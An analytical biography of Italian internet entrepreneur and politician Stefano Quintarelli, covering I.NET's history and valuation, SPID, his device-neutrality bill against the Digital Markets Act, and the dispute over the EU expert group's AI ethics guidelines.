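# Stefano Quintarelli: Italian internet pioneer, member of parliament and EU adviser on AI

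## Who is Stefano Quintarelli, and what did he build in the Italian internet industry?

Stefano Quintarelli, born in 1965 at Negrar near Verona, is an Italian computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded I.NET, one of the country's early commercial internet companies, in 1994. He sat in the Chamber of Deputies from 2013 to 2018 and chaired the steering committee of AgID, the government agency for digital public services. In 2018 he became one of the 52 members of the expert group that advised the European Commission on artificial intelligence. Most published information about his earlier career in the internet industry comes from his own CV or from speaker biographies by conferences and institutes, but much of it can be checked against company announcements, stock exchange records and newspapers of the time.

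### A missed exam in Milan

In *From University to civil and commercial networks*, Quintarelli starts his story with the snowfall of January 1985, which blocked traffic and communications over half of Italy. He lived in Verona and studied information science at the University of Milan, where students registered for exams at terminals in the library. He arrived too late to register and missed the exam. Modems, which let one computer call another over a telephone line, already existed, and he thought students could use them to log on to the university's computer remotely. He asked a janitor how to do this, and the janitor sent him to the librarian, Giancarlo Dalto, who sent him to the head of the department, Gianni Degli Antoni. Degli Antoni approved the idea and wrote an invitation to other students. Ten people came to the first meeting a week later.

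They called themselves MI.NE.R.S., for Milano Network Researchers and Students. By Quintarelli's account, they built the remote exam registration he had wanted, then library bookings and software for thesis papers. They also ran a bulletin board, a computer that people dialled into by modem to read and leave messages, and linked it to Fidonet, an international network of such boards. Their e-mail network used "store and forward", in which each machine kept outgoing messages and sent them during its next telephone call to a neighbouring machine, so nobody needed a permanent connection. The group grew from little more than a committee of five to almost 500 members by the end. Quintarelli lists the antivirus developer John McAfee among its contacts abroad.

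The group's founding date is less clear than the anecdote suggests. GARR's *Stefano Quintarelli* (2018), a speaker biography from a conference of the Italian research network, gives 1989, as does the Nexa Center, a research institute in Turin where he is a trustee. An informal circle from 1985 may have become a proper association four years later, but that is a guess. The GARR biography also credits the group with Italy's first student association for computer networking, its first independent e-mail network and the first system for registering for university exams online. These claims, like the list of what the group built, come from Quintarelli and people introducing him.

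According to his *Curriculum vitae*, Quintarelli was self-employed for ten years from 1984, writing software and training staff, mainly for Olivetti and Enidata, and running two small businesses, one in computer security and one in multimedia training for banks. The same document dates his degree from 1984 to 2006. If those dates are right, he finished it twelve years after founding I.NET.

### What I.NET sold

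Quintarelli founded I.NET with Marco Negri and Franco Groppi. Their "business angel", a private investor who backs a young firm, was Roberto Galimberti of the software company Etnoteam. An article in the daily l'Unità, *Sbarca in Borsa e.Biscom domani il collocamento* (Di Giovanni, 2000), broadly agrees, tracing I.NET to three people working with the University of Milan in 1994.

I.NET was an internet service provider (ISP), a company that sells internet connections and related services such as hosting. To go online in 1994, a business needed a line to a provider whose network already reached the rest of the internet. It could rent a leased line, which was a permanent circuit between its office and the provider, or use a dial-up line, calling the provider by modem whenever it wanted to send or fetch something. Dial-up was cheaper but slower. The provider gave the customer's machines their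 internet addresses and carried their traffic to and from the rest of the internet. It could also host the customer's website on computers in its own building, where the power and the connection were more reliable than in an ordinary office.

According to InternetNews' *I.NET Announces New Market Stock Offer*, a report based on information from the company, I.NET was the first provider in the Italian business sector to offer "managed" connectivity, in which the provider also helps the customer run the connection.

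In September 1999, BT, the former British telephone monopoly, announced that it was buying a stake in I.NET (BT, 1999). By then I.NET had about 100 technical and service staff and more than 3,500 large and medium customers, including La Repubblica, Benetton, Banca Intesa and the Italian stock exchange. Its turnover for the year was 39.6 billion lire, or about €20 million. I.NET also became the host of the Milan Internet Exchange (MIX), where providers connect their networks directly so that traffic between their customers need not pass through a third company's lines. The exchange was neutral, so hosting it gave I.NET no monopoly, but it put the company at the physical centre of the Italian network. The GARR biography describes I.NET's premises as the first site of the exchange, and InternetNews reported at the time that I.NET had been chosen as host.

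It is harder to establish how much of this was Quintarelli's doing. According to his CV, he was at the company from June 1994 to December 2006 as founder, director and manager, and his duties included sales, marketing, strategy, regulation and dealings with financial analysts. He puts I.NET's eventual size at about 450 people and €80 million in revenue. In the announcements and press reports of 1999 and 2000, though, Galimberti, the chief executive, speaks for the company. Quintarelli was one of three founders, and biographers who call him simply "founder of I.NET" leave out the other two.

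### Was it the first?

In his CV, Quintarelli calls I.NET the first commercial provider in Italy aimed at the professional market. The Innovation Group's *Stefano Quintarelli* (2012), a biography from a Milan consultancy, uses the same wording. The Nexa Center omits the professional market, calling I.NET "the first commercial ISP in Italy", and the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* also omits "commercial", calling it "the first Italian Internet Provider".

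That last version is the weakest. The IT History Society's directory of computing companies lists Inrete, which Giorgio Bernardi and Luigi Bussolino formed in the same year, as the first Italian provider. The entry reads much like a company's description of itself and gives no month, so it does not settle who came first either, but it does show that more than one company of 1994 claims the distinction. Quintarelli's own narrow claim may well be true, since I.NET specialised in business customers from early on, but no independent record from the period confirms it.

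ASFOR's *Giuseppe Stefano Quintarelli*, a profile from an Italian association for management education, says instead that he founded the first Italian business internet provider to be listed on the stock market. This fits the evidence better, because Tiscali, which listed in Milan earlier, had become known for free internet access.

### What it was worth

*Stefano Quintarelli*, a staff profile from the think tank CEPS, calls I.NET the "first Italian internet unicorn". "Unicorn" usually means a privately held start-up worth at least a billion dollars. The term dates from 2013, so the label is retrospective, but four prices from 1999 and 2000 can be used to test whether I.NET met the definition.

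| Date | Price | Implied value of all of I.NET |
|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | BT agrees to pay about £13 million for 32.5% | 13 ÷ 0.325 = £40 million, roughly €60 million |
| March 2000 | 834,300 shares on offer at €138 to €176 each | about €515 million to €735 million |
| November 2000 | The share price in Milan | about €1.1 billion |
| November 2000 | BT pays €202.4 million for 49.1% of the holding company that owned most of I.NET | about €645 million to €825 million |

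The range for March 2000 is wide because the offer price was a range and because sources differ on how much of the company was for sale. BT (2000) put it at 20%, while Borsa Italiana, which runs the Milan exchange, records 22.3%. The last row is also uncertain because the holding company, which owned 63.8% of I.NET before the flotation, may have owned less afterwards, though still a majority.

So the value of I.NET rose eight- to twelvefold in under seven months, though the business had changed little as far as the figures show. Di Giovanni counted 142 employees in March 2000, up from about 100, and the same "over 3,500" customers that BT had reported in September. One fund manager told Di Giovanni approvingly that the company was already in profit. The market had changed more. The index of the Nuovo Mercato, Milan's exchange for young technology companies, reached its all-time peak on 10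 March 2000, according to Borsa Italiana, two weeks before the I.NET offer opened. Investors asked for more than twenty times the shares available, and Borsa Italiana counted over two million people applying in the I.NET offer and that of the telecoms company e.Biscom, which ran in the same weeks. The £40 million may also somewhat understate the firm's value in 1999, because BT's purchase was part of a larger deal that included an option to buy more shares later.

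On the strict definition, then, I.NET was never a unicorn. The last price anyone paid for it as a private company was at most €735 million. It did pass a billion euros once its shares were trading, and a looser use of the word might let that count. (In dollars it was a near miss: a euro was worth about 86 US cents in November 2000, which makes €1.1 billion some $950 million, though the shares may have stood higher in the spring.)

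I.NET was not the first, even on the loose definition. CNNfn's *Italian ISP soars in debut* (1999) reported that Tiscali was worth just over €1 billion, or $1.08 billion, on its first morning of trading on 27 October 1999, five months before I.NET listed. E.Biscom also listed five days before I.NET, selling 21.6% of its shares for €1,672 million, which values the whole company at about €7.7 billion. Borsa Italiana's *How Listing is developing* reports that only six of the forty companies on the Nuovo Mercato were worth more than €800 million at the end of 2000. Based on BT's November figure, I.NET was probably one of them.

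None of this measures Quintarelli's own fortune. BT bought its first 32.5% proportionally from all existing shareholders, so anyone who held shares in 1999 sold about a third of them at the £40 million valuation, before the boom raised the company's value.

### "Sold to British Telecom in 2000"

The GARR biography also states that I.NET was "sold to British Telecom in 2000", but the sale took place over more than eight years. BT completed its purchase of the 32.5% in November 1999. It then put those shares into a new holding company, INet BV, and other shareholders added a further 31.3%. Because BT's contribution was slightly larger, it owned 50.9% of the holding company, which owned 63.8% of I.NET. BT therefore controlled I.NET before its shares began trading in Milan, with an economic interest of only about a third. Di Giovanni was already describing I.NET as a subsidiary of British Telecom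 in March 2000, days before the offer opened.

I.NET went public on 4 April 2000. In November BT exercised its option and bought out its partners in the holding company, which is presumably the sale the biography refers to. I.NET itself stayed on the stock exchange, with outside shareholders, for another seven years. In spring 2001 BT (2001) announced a plan to transfer its French hosting business, Fluxus, to I.NET in exchange for more shares. VareseNews (2005) reported on a new data centre with 5,000 square metres of server rooms, which I.NET expected to double its capacity and its clientele. By 2005 the business had moved away from selling plain connections towards hosting and security.

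In February 2007 BT (2007) bought the 13.6% of I.NET still held by Etnoteam, the company's original backer. This raised BT's stake to 64.4%, and it announced a public offer for the rest. Some investors kept their shares. Consob's *I.NET SPA Azionariato* (2008), the market regulator's record of shareholders, lists BT at 70.05% and the fund manager Trafalgar at 8.2% on 10 January 2008. According to Borsa Italiana, I.NET left the exchange the next day, when it merged into the unlisted BT Italia. Quintarelli's CV misdates this to 2007. By his own dates, he had left in December 2006, a few weeks before BT began to buy out the minority shareholders, after seven years as a manager in a company under BT's control.

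### Trade bodies, a newspaper group and a failed candidacy

While at I.NET, Quintarelli served on the board of AIIP, the association of Italian internet providers, and became its president. According to the GARR biography, I.NET had helped create the association. He was also a founding member and director of CLUSIT, the Italian association for information security, and took part in its working groups on protecting critical national infrastructure. He dealt with telecoms rules through this work and his responsibility for regulatory affairs at I.NET, well before he stood for office. According to his CV, he also advised members of parliament, ministers and regulators without pay. From 2009 to 2011 he sold strategic and regulatory advice to telecoms and media companies.

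In April 2011 he joined the group that publishes Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main financial newspaper, as director general of its digital division. He describes the job as reorganising the group's digital activities and setting their strategy. From February 2012 he also chaired Fabbrica 24, the group's start-up incubator. He left both posts in July 2012. The GARR biography gives the impression that he joined the group straight from BT in 2007, omitting four years of consulting and small investments. ASFOR describes him as the group's chief information officer, which is not the job listed in his CV.

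His last months there overlapped with a campaign to make him president of AGCOM, Italy's telecommunications and broadcasting regulator. In May 2012 the trade press reported that internet users and the PDL, Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right party, supported him. The Italian chapter of the Internet Society, an international association that promotes the open internet, published a declaration in his favour that likened him to a great figure of the Renaissance. The post went instead to Angelo Marcello Cardani, an economist who had worked closely with the prime minister, Mario Monti. In March 2013 Quintarelli entered parliament as a deputy for Scelta Civica, a party Monti had since founded.

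## What did he do in Parliament and at Italy's digital agency?

Quintarelli took his seat in the Chamber of Deputies on 15 March 2013 as an independent on Scelta Civica's list, and later sat with its successor group, Civici e Innovatori. According to his CV, he joined the committee on transport, post and telecommunications, then moved to the one on EU policy, where he led his party's members. He also ran Scelta Civica's digital programme and helped start a cross-party group on technological innovation. He advised the minister for public administration in Enrico Letta's government, and the deputy minister for economic development under Letta and Matteo Renzi.

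In 2014 the Chamber set up a commission of deputies, including Quintarelli, and outside experts to write a declaration of internet rights. FIRSTonline's *Camera, online draft Internet rights* described it as the first parliamentary study commission on the subject in Italy. The commission put its draft online for four months of public comment from 27 October. The final text, published in July 2015, treats internet access as a fundamental right and endorses net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It has no legal force. In La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Internet ha i suoi diritti, mancano ancora i doveri*, a critic complained that the commission had dropped the word "duties" from the title and said little about them. The declaration was written collectively, so it isn't clear which passages are Quintarelli's, but he was already trying to make net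 neutrality binding through his own bill.

### What the AgID chair could decide

Quintarelli became chair of AgID's steering committee on 11 July 2014. He reportedly stayed until 2021, three years after leaving Parliament.

Some biographies overstate his role by calling him "president of AgID". The director general runs the agency, is its legal representative and is responsible for its results. The steering committee sets the strategic direction, and its members represent the prime minister's office, several ministries and the regional and local authorities. Through it, Quintarelli could influence the agency's priorities, but he did not manage its staff, sign its contracts or deliver its projects. Alessandra Poggiani became director general the month he was appointed, and Antonio Samaritani succeeded her in 2015.

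### SPID

AgID's best-known project of those years was SPID, the public digital identity system, which opened in March 2016. It lets people use one login for the tax office, the pensions institute, their town council and some private companies. Companies accredited by AgID, such as Poste Italiane, Aruba and InfoCert, issue the logins instead of the state. They check a person's identity once, in person or remotely, and then confirm it online.

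Suppose someone wants to see their pension record:

1. They open the pensions institute's website, choose to enter with SPID and pick their identity provider from a list.
2. The website sends their browser to the provider with a signed request, which specifies how strong the login must be and which personal details the institute needs.
3. They log in on the provider's own page, so the pensions institute never sees the password.
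4. The provider shows them which details it is about to pass on, such as name and tax code, and sends the browser back with a signed statement of who they are.
5. The institute checks the signature, matches the statement to its own request and opens the record.

The login has three levels of security. Level 1 needs only a username and password. Level 2, which most public services require, adds a one-time code or a confirmation in an app, so a stolen password is not enough. Level 3 adds a cryptographic key held on a secure device such as a smart card. One weakness of the design is that the identity provider, often a private company, learns which services its customers log in to.

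Quintarelli probably helped to shape SPID, but the evidence is not enough to call him its creator, as biographies often do. He had the opportunity to contribute, since Parliament wrote the system into law in August 2013, while he was a deputy and, by his own account, an adviser on digital matters to the Letta government. He also had relevant experience. His CV lists work on an early certification authority for banks (a body that vouches for identities online) and a patent on authentication for wireless networks. The CV, which he wrote after becoming chair at AgID, does not mention SPID, but that may be only because he wrote it before the system opened. AgID's staff and the identity providers built the system.

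By 2025 Italians had activated about 40 million SPID identities, in a country of 59 million people, though one person can hold more than one. The system's future is uncertain because several providers have begun charging an annual fee for logins that used to be free, and the government has been promoting the electronic identity card as an alternative. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Italy's version, IT-Wallet, is part of the government's IO app and holds documents such as the driving licence and health card on the phone. Owners can show a document directly, without an identity provider confirming who they are each time.

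### A right to install and to remove

Quintarelli presented the bill he is best known for on 8 July 2014, with 22 other deputies, three days before his AgID appointment. It is usually dated to 2015, when a committee began to examine it. Its official title translates as "Provisions on the supply of internet services for the protection of competition and users' freedom of access".

The report introducing the bill, *Disposizioni in materia di fornitura dei servizi della rete internet* (Quintarelli, Coppola and colleagues, 2014), compares personal computers with smartphones and tablets. The owner of a personal computer could install any program from any source, so no company controlled the software market. On smartphones and tablets, people get nearly all their apps through the maker of the platform, which sets the rules of its store and keeps on average 30% of the price. In one example, a publisher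 that sells a newspaper on the iPad no longer pays for printing and delivery, but pays 30% to Apple and 15% VAT in Luxembourg. (Quintarelli had until recently run the digital division of a newspaper group.) Competition law could in principle deal with such cases, but only after the damage was done and after years in court. The deputies wanted rules that applied in advance. As a precedent, they cited Italian television law, which already provided for decoders that accepted smartcards from any pay-TV company.

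Most of the bill concerned internet providers, the business Quintarelli had come from. It barred them from slowing down particular services, from pricing a connection according to the apps used on it, and from selling access to part of the internet as "internet access". Article 4, the new part, extended the same idea to devices, so supporters spoke of "device neutrality". Users would have the right to find lawful software in a format that suited their device, to use it on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and to delete what they did not want. The platform's owner could not restrict these rights by contractual, technical or economic means, or through the design of the user experience.

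In 2017, an iPhone owner could not install an encrypted messaging app that its developer offered only on its own website, because Apple's phones accepted apps only from Apple's store. Article 4 would have made this technical block unlawful. It would also have stopped Apple from achieving the same result by forbidding developers to publish elsewhere, charging extra for outside apps, or showing so many warnings that people gave up. The owner could have complained to Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law and would have decided whether Apple had broken the rule. *Disposizioni in materia di fornitura dei servizi della rete internet* (Andreuccioli, 2017), a briefing by the Senate's research service, confirms that this authority would have enforced article 4, while the communications regulator AGCOM enforced the rules for internet providers.

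The Chamber added these enforcement rules to the original four-article bill. It also added an exception under which users could not remove software that the law required or that was essential to the operation or security of the device, the network or the data on it.

### Too strong or too weak?

Confindustria Digitale, the employers' federation for the digital industry, raised objections to the bill in *Esame del disegno di legge n. 2484* (2017), a paper for a Senate hearing on 25 January 2017. Its members included the telecoms operators, the makers of consumer electronics and AIIP, the providers' association that Quintarelli had once led. The federation said companies would face two sets of rules that might diverge, because the EU had adopted its own net neutrality regulation since the bill was presented. It also thought the bill defined a platform so broadly that many suppliers might have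 to change their products for Italy alone, and it warned that letting users install anything would let in malware.

The objection about duplicate rules applied most strongly to the articles on internet providers. Angelo Marcello Cardani, who had won the AGCOM presidency for which Quintarelli's supporters had campaigned in 2012, welcomed the bill in *Audizione del Presidente* (2016) but asked the Senate committee to fit it to the EU regulation. The digital rights network EDRi had liked an earlier draft, but argued in *Loopholes creeping into the Italian proposal on net neutrality* that the amended text let providers sell faster lanes as an "additional service", against EU law. The first version had already allowed paid priority if the customer asked for it, so the loophole was not entirely new.

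The most important objection to article 4 concerns security, and the article was poorly drafted on this point. Its exception for essential software covered only removal, and no comparable exception let a manufacturer refuse a dangerous app that was lawful. The consumer groups Altroconsumo and BEUC argued in BEUC's *Bill n. 2484* (2017), a letter to the president of the Senate, that the bill had adequate security safeguards. Their argument is convincing for removing software but not for installing it.

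Antonio Sassano, an academic from Rome, had the opposite worry. In *DDL Quintarelli* (2017), he called article 4 right in principle but weak, because it is very hard to say in advance which software is "essential". He thought Apple could always defend its own code as essential, so the threat to the iPhone was only theoretical.

On 23 June 2017, Velvet News' *iPhone, un disegno di legge può metterlo al bando in Italia*, based on a story in Corriere della Sera, reported that the bill might ban the iPhone. It quoted an unnamed Apple manager: "We'll end up having to make a phone just for Italy." Simone Brunozzi, writing on the website Boing Boing with Quintarelli's support, said the claim of a ban was simply wrong.

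Quintarelli defended the law in La Stampa, and Blitz Quotidiano's *Legge anti iPhone, slitta il voto al Senato. Ecco perché* quotes him at length. He said that the law would not force any company to change its practices. He said it would only offer a shorter procedure than antitrust where deliberate discrimination harmed a user, with a fine of at most one five-hundredth of the one the European Commission had just imposed on Google. That fine was €2.42 billion, so he meant at most about €5 million. Apple could have afforded to pay that, which undercuts the talk of a ban. But his description is also milder than the law's text. Article 4 does not mention deliberate intent or harm, and it bars platforms from limiting users' rights "in any way".

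### How the bill stopped

The Chamber's transport and telecommunications committee passed the bill in July 2016 on the Chamber's behalf, as Italian procedure allows. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Yes the House at the first Italian law on neutrality* (2016), which circulates in a machine translation, gives the vote as 27 to nil. Accounts of the bill usually say that the Chamber itself passed it unanimously.

The Senate could also have passed the bill in committee. According to the Senato della Repubblica's *Lavori pubblici, comunicazioni (8ª)* (2017), the record of the responsible committee, the junior minister Antonello Giacomelli said on 8 February that the text was fully consistent with EU law and that the government wanted it approved quickly. A senator from the Democratic Party (PD), the largest party in the governing majority, then proposed that the committee pass it directly. Six days later the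 chairman reported that the political groups did not all agree, so the bill needed a vote of the full Senate. The record does not name the groups that objected.

On 10 May the committee approved the Chamber's text without changes. Giacomelli liked an amendment that would have let customers use their own modem, but he asked its sponsor to withdraw it because any change would have sent the bill back to the Chamber. The bill then needed only a floor vote, due on a Thursday in late June. Amid objections from parts of the PD that the law attacked free enterprise and Apple in particular, the Senate postponed the vote, which never took place.

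The Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group that campaigned for the bill, blames Apple. It says one of the company's Brussels lobbyists came to Rome in the week of 21 June, and that within two days the government and the PD's head of innovation, Sergio Boccadutri, had turned against the bill. The group provides no documents to prove this. Quintarelli (2023) told a similar story on the Nexa Center's mailing list. He described a long, unpleasant meeting with a company's head of institutional relations in Brussels, who suggested he could have a brilliant career in Silicon Valley after Parliament. He did not name the company, and no one else has confirmed the conversation.

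The Senate's own papers contain better evidence of lobbying by the wider industry. The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni in materia di fornitura dei servizi della rete internet* (2017), the list of floor amendments dated 13 September, contains a motion by Senator Anitori that repeats whole passages of Confindustria Digitale's January paper almost word for word. The motion also reproduces a grammatical slip, *abbiamo* ("we have") for *abbiano* ("they have"). In another motion, Senator Di Biagio asked the government to protect operators' freedom to offer free or cheap locked devices to keep their customers, which was a telecoms company's concern more than Apple's. The list also includes four separate proposals to delete article 4, from the left as well as the centre-right, though their sponsors withdrew two of them.

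So industry arguments reached the Senate floor, sometimes in the industry's own words. This was ordinary lobbying, and it does not establish that Apple changed the government's mind in two days. Some senators had already refused the shortcut in February, four months before the alleged visit.

The last obstacle was TRIS, a procedure that requires EU member states to submit draft technical rules, including rules for online services, to the European Commission and wait before adopting them. The government notified the bill in the autumn. The Hermes Center considered this a pretext, because the bill protected consumers and set no technical standard. The government had a legal argument, since courts can refuse to apply a rule that a state should have notified and did not. Its timing is harder to defend, because Confindustria Digitale had called for the procedure in January and the government spent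 the following months urging quick approval instead. The comment period ran until 25 January 2018, but the president dissolved Parliament on 28 December 2017, and the bill lapsed.

### The bill and the Digital Markets Act

In the same 2023 message, Quintarelli wrote that his provisions had ended up in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms. The two texts are similar on the two central rights, but they differ in whom they bind and how severe their penalties are.

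| | Italian bill, as the Chamber passed it | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Platforms of any size, except those for specialised uses | "Gatekeepers" that the Commission designates, normally with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Installing from outside the official store | A user's right, on fair terms | The gatekeeper must allow it and make it technically possible, including rival app stores |
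| Refusing an app for security reasons | No explicit exception | Allowed if strictly necessary, proportionate and justified |
| Removing apps already on the device | Yes, unless essential or required by law | Yes, unless essential and impossible for others to supply separately |
| Enforcement | Italian competition authority, fines up to about €5 million | European Commission, fines up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

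The DMA avoids much of what Confindustria Digitale had objected to in 2017, because it applies across the EU, defines its targets by size and lets a manufacturer block an app that endangers the device. It is also far more expensive to ignore. Apple has let iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival stores since March 2024, but it still considers this dangerous. Prima Pagina News' *Apple* (2025) reported that the company had asked the Commission to repeal the law, arguing that it exposed users to risks they had previously been protected from.

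Quintarelli's bill resembles the DMA, but there is no known evidence that those who drafted the DMA worked from the Italian text. EURACTIV's *Italy set to pull ahead of Brussels on online platform regulation*, an article from before the Chamber's vote that he reposted in 2022, called the bill the first national legislation in Europe to address how platforms might discriminate against apps. BEUC's letter of 2017 suggested that it could serve as an example for EU rules. Campaigners were still using its vocabulary when the DMA went through the European Parliament, as in the Free Software Foundation Europe's appeal *Digital Markets Act* (2021). These groups could have brought the idea to EU lawmakers, but the Commission also had its own competition cases against Google and Apple to draw on.

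## What part did he play in the EU expert group on AI?

The European Commission named Quintarelli to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, a few months after he left Parliament. Outsiders cannot tell which passages of the group's documents are his, because the members worked under a confidentiality rule. He compared it to the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. He explained and defended the group's work publicly on the Nexa Center's mailing list, which has an open archive.

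### How the Commission chose 52 people

In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy that aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. Several member states were starting to draft their own ethical principles, but the Commission wanted a single European set so that companies selling across the EU would know which to follow.

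The Commission had already invited applications for an expert group. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the official register entry, gives the dates of the call as 9 March to 9 April. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Officials looked for a balance of gender, age and origin as well as expertise. The people they chose came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. The group was to write ethics guidelines for those who build and use AI, and to recommend policies and investments to the EU and its governments. It had nine months to write the guidelines. Another of the Commission's expert groups, with only nine members, had the same amount of time to write a single report.

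The balance between interests caused more trouble than the balance between countries. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM in *No red lines*. Lobby associations brought industry's total to 26 seats, half the group. The other members included four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had one of its own AI experts in the group. The Commission said it invited so many companies because the guidelines would be voluntary and companies would have to apply them. Quintarelli, an entrepreneur who also chaired AgID's steering committee, does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

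### The draft and the price of a trip to Rome

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft said trustworthy AI needed both an "ethical purpose" (respect for fundamental rights, the law and ethical principles) and technical reliability. It listed five principles (do good, do no harm, respect human autonomy, be just, be explicable) and derived ten requirements from them. It also stated that, on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

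De Martin (2018), in *European expert group seeks feedback on draft ethics guidelines*, shared the draft with the Nexa list, and Quintarelli called on Twitter for comments from Italy. Giacomo Tesio, a software developer, responded in January. He objected mainly that the draft left out responsibility. He argued that a program cannot relieve a human being of legal liability for what it calculates or does, because otherwise people would no longer be equal before the law. He found the paragraph on accountability far too mild because it mentioned compensation and apologies but not prison. He also wanted to ban the use of "black boxes", systems whose workings nobody can inspect, on data from people. Regulators could then allow individual uses after serious studies had proved the benefits and identified the drawbacks for others.

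Tesio added that the Commission had prejudged the matter. The first pillar of its strategy was to increase the use of AI, and he asked how anyone could assess a technology objectively after deciding to spread it.

Quintarelli replied that the document was only an input for policymakers, not a decision. Tesio answered that policymakers would treat it as authoritative and that lax rules would follow. Quintarelli compared the document to someone reporting that a trip to Rome costs 80 euros, which the head of the family then weighs against the other options. Tesio did not see the point of the comparison because, as far as he could tell, the politicians had already decided where to go.

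Quintarelli was right about the group's formal position, since the Commission has around 700 expert groups and need not follow any of them. But the draft was full of judgements, including the one about benefits and risks, and these, unlike the price of a ticket, depend on who makes them. He also left the two main objections unanswered. Tesio's ban would have been very broad, because many ordinary tools, such as speech recognition, are opaque and run on human data, but it deserved a reply on its merits. The final text partly satisfied him on responsibility. In April he noted that the group had greatly extended that part and now required someone to be accountable for a system before and after its use.

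### Lawful, ethical and robust

The public consultation drew more than 500 comments. Many people complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, as if a company could follow ethical principles instead of obeying the law. The group asked a few of its members to revise the text to remove that impression. The final Ethics Guidelines of 8 April 2019 therefore define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Each is necessary, but none is enough on its own. A system can obey every law and still be unethical, because legislation often lags behind technology, and a system built with good intentions can still do harm if it breaks down.

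The five principles became four. "Do good" disappeared, and Smuha lists it among the points the members disputed most. From the remaining four the group derived seven requirements, and it turned each requirement into a list of questions for the people building or using a system. Suppose a city council wants software to rank applicants for public housing. Its questions might look like this:

| Requirement | A question for the council |
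|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can an official overrule the ranking? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Does the same application always get the same score, and what happens if the software fails? |
| Privacy and data governance | Are the applicants' data correct, and who can see them? |
| Transparency | Can the council explain to a family why it is low on the list? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does the ranking put disabled people or immigrants at a disadvantage? |
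| Societal and environmental well-being | What does the system do to neighbourhoods, and how much energy does it use? |
| Accountability | Can an outsider audit the system, and where can a rejected applicant appeal? |

The requirements can conflict. For example, the model that produces the most accurate ranking may be the hardest to explain. The council should then weigh accuracy against explainability and record its reasons. If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, it should not use the system in that form. The guidelines are not binding, so a council that ignores them faces no penalty.

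### Metzinger's charge

The Commission welcomed the guidelines in a formal communication on the day they came out. Soon afterwards Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked them in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He thought they lacked substance on concrete uses and long-term risks. He also accused industry of ethics washing, by which he meant that companies organise ethical debates to buy time and to delay or prevent binding rules. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with drafts for the guidelines, shared his disappointment and quoted his praise for their basis in European fundamental rights.

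Metzinger's most specific complaint concerned "red lines", uses of AI that should be forbidden outright. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define them. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger said industry members then pressed for the term to be removed. The final version does not contain "red lines" or "non-negotiable" and uses "critical concerns" and "tensions" instead.

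Ursula Pachl, another member, supported his account. She represented BEUC, the consumer federation that had backed Quintarelli's device neutrality bill in 2017. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had gotten "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Some of what Metzinger disliked did not come from industry. He had also wanted a section on the long-term risk that AI systems might become conscious or escape human control, but two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed, and only a footnote survived. His claim that "trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense", which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprinted, is weaker still. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy, but in the final guidelines the term covers the people and organisations around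 a system as well as the machine.

### Nine points in reply

De Martin posted the opening of the article on the Nexa list on the afternoon of 10 April. Fifteen minutes later Quintarelli answered Metzinger in nine points. He began by saying that many of the statements were simply false and offensive, but did not say which.

Six of the points were about how the group worked. The group included people from all sides. It agreed the whole document by consent and voted only once, on a minor matter, because time was short. It was free enough to change its own goal from "trusted" AI, meaning AI that people happen to trust, to "trustworthy" AI, which deserves that trust. Members had ample room to contest the wording, and once spent two hours changing "must" to "should". Anyone could have recorded a dissenting opinion or refused to sign without leaving the group. Nobody, including Metzinger, did either.

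In the other three points, Quintarelli wrote that Metzinger had broken the confidentiality rule in articles and interviews, had never raised these criticisms inside the group, and had once come to a meeting with a film crew. In a second message he accused Metzinger of knowingly breaking formal and ethical commitments to the others. He conceded that the text could certainly be better and that there were at least 52 opinions on how. He thought this was normal when independent people write together, as it had been with the declaration of internet rights.

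Smuha confirms that the rules called for consensus, every member signed, and nobody filed a dissent. That counts against any suggestion that industry outvoted the rest. It is weaker evidence of what the members thought of the text, since according to its first page they do not all agree with every statement in it. Metzinger could consistently sign a document that he considered both the best available and too weak, though his later protest would have been more convincing if he had recorded a dissent.

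Smuha further argues that consensus stopped any one interest from imposing its views. This is true, but consensus also makes proposals easy to block. A ban needs everyone's agreement, and if some members refuse, only a vague "concern" remains. Industry held half the seats in the group, so the consensus rule protected companies from red lines.

Quintarelli's example of the two-hour debate does not help his case much either. It shows that members could argue about a single word for as long as they liked, but they ended up with the weaker wording.

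Quintarelli's claim that Metzinger never raised his criticisms inside the group is hard to accept as it stands. Smuha says members argued about the long-term risks until the last hour of the last meeting, and Haggstrom recalls working with Metzinger on text for the guidelines near the end. Quintarelli may have meant only the accusation of ethics washing, which Metzinger could have made only in the press.

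Quintarelli also cited the paragraph on autonomous weapons as proof of the group's independence. The members decided to include it even though defence is not an EU competence and lay outside their mandate. This is good evidence that the Commission did not dictate the text. It doesn't show independence from industry, whose influence was Metzinger's complaint. Autonomous weapons had also been on his list of red lines before they became a "critical concern".

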